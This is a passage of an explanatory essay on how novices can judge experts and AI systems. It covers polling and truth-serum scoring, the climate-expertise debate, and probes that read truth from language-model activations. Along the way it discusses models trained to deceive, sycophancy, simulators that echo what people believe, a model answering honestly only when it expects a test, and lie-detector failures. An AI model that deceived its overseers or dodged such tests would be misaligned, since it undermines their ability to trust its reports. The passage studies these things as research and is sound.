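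The method cannot detect a mistake that every model makes. Liu estimates how often this happens by multiplying the probability that all *M* models are wrong by *s*^*M*, where *s* is the chance that a model which errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on the same 10% of questions, they agree on the tempting answer on about 0.6% of all questions when *s* is 0.5, and on about 6.6% when *s* is 0.9. In Liu's tests, the models never all agreed on a wrong answer to the competition problems, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of questions in a broad test with ten options per question.

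For simulators of the same novice, *s* is close to 1, and the tempting answer is whatever the novice believes. Having many possible answers then doesn't make the simulators less likely to agree on a wrong one, because their mistakes aren't independent.

Liu's success in mathematics also does not extend to every question that lacks a convenient check. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested polling methods on five sets of such questions and found no consistent gain in accuracy, even with 25 times the compute needed for a single answer.

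### Answers more common than people expect

If the majority shares a mistake, a novice needs a way to recognise a minority that knows better. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than people predicted.

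Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, since both sides were about equally confident. But those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

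To see why this identifies the right answer, imagine two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say yes. In the other, it isn't and 60% say yes. People know these percentages but not which world they live in. If they consider the two worlds equally likely to begin with, each person can treat their own opinion as a clue:

- Someone inclined to say yes gives the first world a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. They therefore predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%, or 78%, will say yes.
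- Someone inclined to say no gives the first world a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. They predict that 66% will say yes.

In the real world, 60% vote yes, while the average prediction is that about 73% will. "No" gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted share of about 27%, so it is surprisingly popular and wins even though most people voted yes.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On state capitals alone it made 48% fewer. For an artwork worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge once for every voter, as happens with Goldman's rumour.

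### Paying for honest answers

The method assumes that people answer honestly. Prelec had already worked on how to encourage honesty in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), which describes a way of scoring answers that nobody can check. Each person's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share of people who gave the same answer to the share that people predicted, minus a penalty for predicting the shares badly.

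In the Philadelphia example, each "yes" scores about −0.20 for the answer and each "no" about 0.42. The lower score gives those who believe yes no reason to lie, because they don't know which world they are in. Averaging over both worlds, they expect about 0.02 for "yes" and −0.33 for "no". Those who believe no expect about 0.17 for "no" and −0.12 for "yes". Everyone does best by giving their real opinion, even those who know they are in the minority.

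This result requires many respondents who share the same background beliefs about how people answer in each possible world, and each person's opinion must be evidence about what others think. Answering honestly is also a respondent's best strategy only if the others answer honestly. And if the available evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer may best fit that evidence and still be false.

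A panel that contains simulators breaks some of these assumptions. Suppose eight simulators say "pads" and expect 99% of the panel to agree, while two truthful mechanics say "bearing" and expect 80% to say "pads". The average prediction for "bearing" is about 5%, but 20% of the panel gives that answer, so the method chooses it. If the simulators model the other mechanics as well as they model the driver, however, they will also predict 20% for "bearing", and no answer will be surprisingly popular. The method would also choose "bearing" if the two dissenters were cranks whose answer nobody else expected.

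### Language models as respondents

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum to train a language model. They gave the model true/false questions along with a user's opinion and sampled a group of responses to each. Every response contained an answer and a prediction of how the group would answer. They then trained the model towards high-scoring responses, without telling it which answers were correct. The share of answers the model changed under pressure from the user fell from 23% before training to 4% afterwards, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

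Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the score favours what the model believes, which may not be correct. Because all the respondents are samples from one model, most of them will share any misconception it has. If the model has learned to predict what people would conclude, the group's shared "belief" may be that prediction.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction, which scores model A's answer by how much it helps model C predict model B's answer. If C gives B's answer a probability of 30% before reading A's answer and 60% afterwards, A's score is log(0.6) − log(0.3), or about 0.69.

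The third model can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network). They then used peer prediction, with scores from a model about one-sixtieth its size, to recover most of the truthfulness it had lost. When AI judges rated answers directly instead, they did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

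The paper proves that honest answers are the models' best policy if they all share the same background beliefs. It treats that condition as unrealistic, so it also proves an approximate version for large and varied groups. In both proofs, a model can report its own answer or distort it, but the models have no other shared information to coordinate on. Models that simulate the novice do have such information, because they could all coordinate on what the novice believes.

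This could give simulators higher scores than truthful experts. Suppose the scoring model assigns equal probability to both answers to a yes/no question and has no information about the novice's belief. Two truthful experts who are each right 95% of the time agree on about 90% of questions, and each scores about 0.38 on average. Two simulators who each repeat the novice's belief 99% of the time agree on 98% of questions and score about 0.60. They lose this advantage if the scoring model already includes the novice's belief, because their answers then add no new information.

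### Stating the truth and the common belief

Qiu and colleagues base their method on a difference between informed and uninformed sources. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, but someone who has made the mistake usually cannot work out the right answer from it. People who knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania could also state the common belief that it is Philadelphia, while those who held that belief took it for the truth and could state nothing else.

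A driver can test a mechanic by asking what is wrong with the car and what the mechanic thinks the driver believes is wrong. If the driver is wrong, a truthful mechanic who understands the driver will give two different answers, while a mechanic who can state only the driver's belief will give the same answer twice. If the driver is right, both mechanics will give matching answers, so matching answers about one fault prove little. But if the driver is wrong about two faults in ten, a truthful mechanic who never errs has only about a 1% chance of giving matching answers for 20 faults in a row.

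Even without knowing the right answers, the driver can notice that the mechanic never disagrees with him. However, a mechanic who knows only what the driver believes could contradict him on two faults in ten, chosen at random. He would then disagree about as often as a truthful mechanic, so counting the disagreements would not show that he was making them up. A simulator that knows the truth, as the SmartVault's predictor might, could also give both answers correctly whenever it expected this test, and otherwise repeat the novice's belief.

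## The climate dispute: can a novice use these tests without expertise?

A driver can question five mechanics separately and compare their answers, but someone who wants to know whether people are warming the climate usually meets the experts in the news or online, after the experts have taken sides. Both sides include people with doctorates. A layperson can't check the temperature records or the computer models, but can look up who the experts are.

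Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that novices can judge experts well enough by looking them up. In a democracy, citizens have to judge policies that depend on science they cannot assess, so Anderson proposes tests for someone with a high-school education and access to the web. The tests should require no more than reading the first few results of a Google search and following the prominent links in them.

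### Anderson's tests

Anderson first ranks people by expertise, from lowest to highest:

1. laypeople
2. people with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied science
3. scientists with doctorates in other fields
4. scientists from other fields who have a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics
5. scientists with doctorates in the field
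6. scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field
7. scientists whose findings other experts use in their own research
8. leaders of the field, who may have developed a widely accepted theory or won a major prize

The weight a layperson should give to someone's opinion rises most steeply over the last three levels. These levels depend on what referees, colleagues and prize committees think of a scientist's work, so they are ratings by what Goldman calls meta-experts.

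The next test is honesty. Warning signs include money from people with a stake in the answer, past plagiarism or faked data, selective use of evidence, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

Anderson also asks whether experts answer to other researchers, which she calls epistemic responsibility. Experts fail this test if they avoid peer review, withhold data without good reason, go to the press before making their case to colleagues, or keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. In Anderson's example, a man who rejects evolution says that no fossils show one species changing into another. When a paleontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, the man repeats his claim, and a layperson can see that he has not answered the paleontologist.

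But a coached advocate could pass this test with a false reply, for example that two of the animals were reptiles.

Finally, the layperson checks whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus, using reviews of published research, surveys of scientists, and statements from bodies such as national academies. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus, and then to accept it even if a few scientists dissent.

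### What a search found in 2010

Anderson tried the tests in April 2010, starting from Wikipedia's article on global warming. Its links led to a 2004 survey of climate research, in which 75% of the papers accepted that people were changing the climate and none rejected it. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. In a 2009 survey, 97% of the climatologists who actively published on climate change said that human activity contributed significantly to it. Thirty-two national science academies agreed.

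The dissenters did much worse. One petition against the consensus claimed more than 31,000 signatures, but only 1,400 of the signers said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* sampled 30 of these and found one active researcher and six who would no longer sign. The organisers had sent out the petition with a report that imitated the layout of a leading journal, including a fake volume number.

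The two sides also responded differently to criticism. In 2003, critics attacked a reconstruction of temperatures over the past thousand years. The US National Academy of Sciences found errors in it but confirmed the main result, and one of the scientists who produced the reconstruction published corrected work. Other scientists reached similar results by different methods. The critics ignored all this and went on alleging fraud.

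The tests therefore gave a clear and correct answer. Yet in Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought people had caused global warming fell from 61% in 2007 to 50% in 2010. Anderson concludes that citizens can judge experts but are often not inclined to, and blames misleading news reports, the separation of people with different politics, and people's tendency to trust experts who share their values.

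Climate change was also an unusually easy case. A commentator objected that a similar search on supply-side economics turns up confusing terminology and no clear reports of a consensus. Anderson replied that knowledgeable citizens ought to provide better sources. Anderson may be right, but then the tests work only where someone trustworthy has already provided good sources.

### Why Levy thinks the tests need expertise

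Levy agrees that people already use tests like Goldman's and Anderson's, and that these tests pick out better experts. But he denies that a novice who is unsure, or on the wrong side, can use them to work out whom to trust. In a lasting dispute, the dissenters can usually pass each test or explain why they failed it, and it takes expertise to see what is wrong with the explanation.

Credentials, for example, can be hard for a novice to judge. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, supported people who cast doubt on climate science. The philosopher Johnny Brennan considers another dissenter, the physicist William Happer, an expert speaking outside his field, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy thinks the difficulty is worse than Brennan allows, because climate science relies on physicists too.

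A novice who asks meta-experts still has to decide which of them to trust. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, may be biased because it tends to miss studies that found no effect and never reached a journal. Dissenters can say that journals also kept out the studies that supported them.

Dissenters can make a similar reply about money. Many climate scientists depend on grants, and all of them care about their reputations. Levy does not think these interests distort their work as much as industry money distorts the dissenters' work, but he thinks a novice would struggle to establish the difference. Some industry money also looks harmless, as when tobacco companies paid for research that drew attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking.

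Levy finds track records less helpful than Goldman does, even for car repairs. If new brake pads work well, the mechanic is evidently good at fitting them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Comparing how often different mechanics recommend new pads would not show whether they did, because their customers may drive differently. In the climate dispute, the dissenters say that scientists have manipulated the temperature record itself.

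Levy makes his argument most fully with the consensus test, which looks like the easiest to apply. Dissenters often admit that most climate scientists agree, but call their agreement groupthink. The novice then has to judge whether the scientists, unlike the guru's followers, are independent enough for their agreement to count.

Scientists cannot be fully independent of one another, because science depends on trust. Co-authors often can't repeat one another's work. A biologist relies on evolutionary theory without being an expert in it, and ignores lines of research that colleagues have abandoned. Levy argues that only people who know a field well can tell how much deference is right for it. A layperson who thinks scientists should check everything for themselves may mistake normal practice for corruption.

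A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this judgement. Suppose that scientists would certainly agree if the theory of human-caused warming were true. If it were false, they would agree only if they had followed one another into the same mistake, which the novice thinks would happen with probability *h*. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is then 1/*h*.

| Novice's view of the field | *h* | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the theory, starting from 50% |
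|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it | 1% | 100 | 99% |
| Distrusts it | 50% | 2 | 67% |

Both novices have seen the same consensus and reasoned correctly from it, but they reach different conclusions because one already trusted the field more. Levy means this when he says the tests extend trust instead of giving it a foundation.

Anderson offers some evidence that could lower *h*. If journals were rejecting dissenters' sound papers, the dissenters could publish them with the referees' comments, and they had not done so. Levy's argument suggests a reply. Overturning a theory this broad would take many laboratories many years, and financial and social pressure might stop anyone from starting, in which case there would be no rejected papers to show. Levy does not believe this has happened, but thinks a novice with serious doubts could not rule it out.

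Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who settles questions in someone else's field. Philosophers generally consider such experts unreliable. A novice who judges whether climate scientists are independent enough does much the same thing with less training, so he thinks that knowing a belief came from such a judgement is a reason to doubt it.

This claim seems too strong for some of Anderson's checks. A novice can ask a journal whether it published a report without knowing any climate science. But such a check catches only crude dishonesty, and a more careful dissenter would pass it.

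### Fields that outsiders can test

Levy's argument would be weaker if novices had a reason to trust a field without already trusting it. Goldman's exoteric checks, such as watching for a predicted eclipse, could provide one. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks which fields have such checks.

Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if ordinary adults can recognise its successes. Most passengers don't understand aeronautical engineering, but they know that planes rarely crash, so they have a reason to respect the licences that aeronautical engineers give one another. A "subtle" field has no such test. To most people, a good proof in number theory looks the same as nonsense. Some subtle fields have links to obvious ones, though. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work.

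A field with neither a test nor a link is a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognise experts. Nguyen suggests morality and aesthetics as likely examples. Other fields, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash, come close because their tests are obscure or hard to apply.

Climate science shares much of its physics with weather forecasting, and anyone can check a weather forecast the next day. This gives a novice some reason to trust people who study the atmosphere, and so to choose a lower *h*. But an accurate forecast for tomorrow is weak evidence about the climate in 2100, and a dissenting physicist can claim some of the credit for it too.

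On an island, people have to use their own abilities to judge advisers. Someone with fairly good moral judgement may therefore find a good adviser, but someone with bad judgement will probably choose one who makes it worse. Nguyen stresses that this can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

Nguyen also describes a partial solution. If an adviser keeps raising arguments that a person had not considered and, on reflection, finds better than their own, the adviser probably knows more than they do. This works for people who already have some expertise, but a skilled persuader could give a complete novice the same experience.

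### Examining one's own judgement

Brennan suggests that novices should examine how they themselves judge experts, which Levy describes as a much-qualified hope. An experiment by Kahan and colleagues, which Anderson reports, shows what novices might find. The researchers showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science, along with a statement that global warming posed a high or a low risk, and asked whether each author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

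| People who said yes | Author said "high risk" | Author said "low risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians who favour collective action | 89% | 51% |
| Individualists who favour hierarchy | 23% | 86% |

The authors who called the risk high and those who called it low had equally strong credentials. Individualists were 3.7 times as likely to accept an author as an expert if he called the risk low, and egalitarians were 1.7 times as likely to do so if he called it high. Both groups were partly judging expertise by whether they liked the author's conclusion.

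Novices can check themselves for bias by asking whether they would have accepted the same person's credentials if that person had said the opposite. They don't need any climate science to answer. Those who discover a bias learn that they have been choosing experts badly, but they still have to find better ones.

### Picking the voice that sounds right

Suppose 20 experts give their sincere answers to a yes/no question, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A novice who already has an opinion looks for an expert who shares it. The novice will almost certainly find one if the opinion is right, and even if it is wrong, the chance that at least one expert shares it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

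Finding an expert who agrees therefore favours the novice's opinion by only 1/0.88, or about 1.14 to 1. With 50 experts to choose from, the ratio is about 1.005 to 1. If the novice had picked one expert at random and that expert had agreed, the ratio would have been 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1.

A novice who chooses an expert who agrees with them gets back *b*(*q*), their own belief, even though the expert isn't simulating them. The expert is sincere and would give everyone the same answer, so the novice would learn nothing from stating opposite beliefs in two conversations. The novice has ignored the useful evidence, which was the number of experts who disagreed. People could do the same with AI systems by asking several and keeping the answer that sounds right. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that choosing between rival AI systems is almost the same problem as choosing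 between human experts.

News organisations often choose experts for their audience, but journalists may be novices too. The science journalist Time (2025) writes in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* that they often lack the competence to assess what their expert sources tell them. Levy thinks that outlets typically choose experts whom viewers would trust after investigating further. An outlet that does this resembles a belief-predicting simulator, even if every expert it interviews is sincere.

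Giving both sides equal time can make matters worse. Suppose individualists like those in Kahan's experiment saw equal numbers of authors who called the risk high and low. They would accept as experts 23% of the first group and 86% of the second, so about 79% of the authors they accepted would call the risk low. If they judged authors the same way but saw 97 who called the risk high for every three who called it low, that figure would be only about 10%.

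Novices can avoid favouring experts who agree with them if they choose one before hearing the answer, for example by drawing a name at random from a list of active climate researchers. The expert's answer is then 9-to-1 evidence for whichever side it supports. But novices still have to trust whoever made the list.

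## Probes: reading a model's internal state

Someone choosing between climate scientists can look up their papers and funding but can't observe their thoughts. Developers can do something like that with a language model, because anyone who has the model's files can record all its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence.

Activations might distinguish sources that give identical answers. In the SmartVault, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, but the predictor attached to it still has to take the thief's screen into account. Reading activations also avoids Friedl and colleagues' theorem, which concerns training on behaviour alone. But activations come without labels, so someone has to work out which of them carry the answer.

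### What a probe computes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. To train one, researchers give the model statements they have already marked true or false. They record the activations at one layer (a stage of the model's computation), often at the statement's last word. Without changing the model, they then find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.

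Given a new statement with activations *x*, a typical probe with weights *w* and a constant *b* outputs

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)).

Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, their weights are 0.8 and 0.3, and *b* is 0. The weighted sum is 1.3, so *p* is about 0.79. The activations therefore look more like those of the statements marked true than those of the statements marked false, but *p* does not necessarily measure how confident the model is.

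Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the probe usually ranks the false statement higher.

A probe that only computes a weighted sum is too simple to infer what a person would conclude from a video. It can detect only what the model has already computed, whereas the SmartVault's reporter could make that inference itself. But a model trained to predict human writing will predict better if it tracks what people believe, so the novice's belief may be among the things a probe can detect.

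### Truth and belief in the same labels

Suppose a model that judges the engineer's programs has one activation for whether a program works and another for whether the engineer would think so. The truth activation is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and the belief activation is stronger, at 2 and −2. On the 80 easy programs, which the engineer labels correctly, the two always have the same sign, so a probe could use either.

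Researchers usually penalise large weights, typically by the sum of their squares. The penalty for reaching any given score is then smallest when each activation's weight is proportional to its size. For example, if the truth activation has size 1 and the belief activation has size 2, their weights could also be 1 and 2. An easy program that works scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. A program that works but looks broken to the engineer scores 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, so the probe classifies it as broken. The probe would classify it correctly if the truth activation were the larger one.

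Adding more easy programs would not help, because the relative size of the two activations would stay the same. Real models do not store truth and belief this neatly, but the example shows why a probe trained on the novice's labels can learn the novice's belief even when every label is right.

### Searching without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's internal representation of truth without using human labels. Truth is useful for many tasks, so a model may represent it internally even if it has been trained to say something else. Burns and colleagues hoped to identify this representation by its logical consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they expected few other features to behave this way.

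Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

1. Turn each question into a pair of contradictory statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from every "No" version, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Let *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ be the probe's outputs for the two versions. Adjust its weights to make the average of (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)² as small as possible.
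4. To answer a question, average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, and choose "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The first term in step 3 rewards probabilities that add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, outputs of 0.9 and 0.9 have a loss of 1.45, and outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss as 0.9 and 0.1, so the method can sort statements into two groups but does not identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups gave the higher accuracy.

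The probes were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that a probe can find the right answer when the output is wrong. It is weaker evidence about misleading prompts in particular, because correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect on the model.

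People knew the answers to all the test questions, so the results could not show whether a probe had found the truth or what a human would say. Burns hoped to tell the two apart in later models. He expected such a model to have only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and choose the right one. On questions that no human can answer, a feature for what people would say should give a probability near 50%, while a feature for the model's own view should give one near 0 or 100%.

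### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, doubt that the list would be short. Representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. Some of those people are confident about questions that nobody can answer, so confidence would not identify the model's own view either.

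They also proved that a probe can reach a loss of 0 without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Such a probe outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. These outputs are perfectly consistent and confident, so the loss is 0. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that a weighted sum of activations can express it.

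In the experiments, though, training did find other features. The probes were meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

They then introduced Alice, an expert on reviews whom everyone copies, and randomly stated that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. In another experiment, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but the prompt did not state her answer to the question being tested. Almost half the probes matched her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting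 weights.

Farquhar and colleagues note that, in the experiment with stated opinions, the probe may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. That is a simpler explanation than the probe having found a simulated person's belief. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations contained the right answers, but the search without labels found something more prominent instead.

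Later methods have the same weakness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. When the prompt also indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

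Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could identify which public political statements were factually correct. All but one family of methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers. A novice who uses a method that doesn't require correct answers usually does so because none are available, and so would not notice the failure.

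*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for labels that fit together well according to the model, and shows the method's limit with a deliberately impossible task. The method had to guess which of two poems a person preferred, where the person always preferred the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than chance. Truth may be a more natural feature than a preference for poems that mention the sun, but the method finds truth only if it is prominent in the model.

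### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

A novice could instead label only questions that are easy enough to get right, and hope that the probe also works on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for example, the model with "Bob" in its prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

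The researchers trained eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions, where the right answer was also what the model was about to output, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. They tested the probes on Bob's hard questions, where the model made Bob's errors.

The probes mostly learned the right answer. The best kind had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that followed Bob's labels and 0.87 for one trained on Alice's hard questions with correct labels. It therefore recovered about 75% of the difference between those two scores, and 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the right answer.

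Contrast-consistent search, which trains without labels, again did worse. It recovered 54% of the difference when it used only Alice's easy questions, and 15% when it used all the questions. Its main advantage is that it can use questions nobody can label, but adding those questions made it worse here.

These are good results for probes trained on easy labels, but the task may have been easier than the novice's. The models had been trained to give Alice's correct answers, which probably made the truth more prominent. When Alice's name was in the prompt, the model also didn't need to work out what Bob would say. However, a model that answers a novice may compute the novice's belief for every question, including the easy ones used to train the probe.

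Canavan and colleagues' results are more mixed. They trained a probe on simple comparisons of numbers, and it also lost accuracy when a character endorsed a solution. But it was the best method for detecting malicious computer commands when the other methods had seen almost no malicious examples, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger of two models. On the smaller model, its AUROC was only 0.67.

### Lie detectors and role-play

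Another remedy is to test or train a probe on cases where the truth is known to differ from a belief. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues created such cases by having three language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly as an ordinary assistant but wrongly in character, which gave them 8,916 responses. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently answered as an assistant.

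At first, each true answer came after the ordinary assistant's instructions, and each false answer came after a character's instructions. A probe could have scored perfectly just by recognising the character's instructions. The researchers therefore also put both answers after the same character's instructions, so that only the answers differed.

They added three tests to find out what else a probe might be detecting. In the first, earlier examples made the false answer more probable than the true one. In the second, the model played someone who privately held the false belief. In the third, only the false answer followed an instruction. For example, if the instruction was to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the true answer was "(13)" and the false one was "[11]".

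The table gives the AUROC of the new probe and four of the eight earlier ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Different instructions | Same instructions | False answer more probable | Character believes false answer | False answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe: simple facts, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
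| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |

Several probes that looked reliable at first did worse than chance once the true and false answers both followed the same instructions. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three extra tests. Most of them ranked a false answer that followed instructions above a true one that didn't, so they were apparently detecting whether an answer followed instructions.

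The new probe's training data included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. Each question appeared with both its right and wrong answers, labelled true or false. The example of the two activations suggests the same remedy, because if the training set includes enough working programs that look broken to the engineer, all correctly labelled, the probe has to give more weight to truth.

von Klinski and colleagues designed this training to remove the influence of obedience and probability, so its perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising. The 0.976 for role-play is better evidence. They still expect that other misleading features remain. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three extra tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instructions.

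Their experiment also could not detect a simulator that had learned what a well-informed person would say. Such a probe could have done as well as one that had learned the truth, because they discarded every question the ordinary assistant got wrong and kept questions such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Correctly labelled examples of well-informed people's mistakes could distinguish the two probes, but, as in the SmartVault, someone would already have to know about the mistakes to label them.

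### Playing a part or changing beliefs

Even a perfect truth probe works only if the model still represents the truth while it plays a role. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026), using 15 characters from history. Ten were real people, such as Darwin, and five were typical figures of their time. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "ether", and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

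They trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. To test behaviour, they had the model assert one of the false beliefs, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the belief.

Giving the model a character in its prompt changed its answers but barely changed how it represented truth. Every character's false beliefs did score slightly higher than the falsehoods the character would have rejected, but they stayed far from the true statements. Further training on Llama 3.3 70B had a wider range of effects:

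| Training | Shift towards "true" | False claims defended | Later answers that relied on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| A longer procedure meant to instil a character | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Narrow harmful training | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. The shift of 0.28 was measured on statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them.

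The challenge gives a novice some evidence without access to activations, but whether standing firm is evidence of truth or of falsehood depends on the model. The model trained on 300 answers in character defended 64.9% of the true statements that its character would have accepted and 14.2% of the false ones, so it was about 4.6 times as likely to defend the true ones. The model with the harmful training defended 35% of truths and 56% of falsehoods, so it was 1.6 times as likely to defend a falsehood.

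The probe results are less certain than the behavioural ones. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may partly track how plausible or coherent a statement is. A similar probe barely beat chance on role-play in von Klinski and colleagues' tests, scoring about 0.6. But von Klinski and colleagues tested the models' own answers, while Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe still separated ordinary true and false statements in a chat, with an AUROC of 0.92. The model was also somewhat more likely to defend statements that the probe scored higher, though the correlation was only 0.21.

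### Descriptions in words

A probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model that takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them in words. The SmartVault's owner could ask it what the predictor represents about the diamond.

The owner would then have to decide whether to believe the oracle. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept may be present in the activations even though the oracle can't put it into words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is right.

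*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two models. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for a close reconstruction, so the method needs no labels from the novice and doesn't reward the first model for writing what a reader wants to believe.

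But a description can help reconstruct an activation without being true or useful, for example by repeating the text the model was reading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although ordinary probes were better at classifying the same activations.

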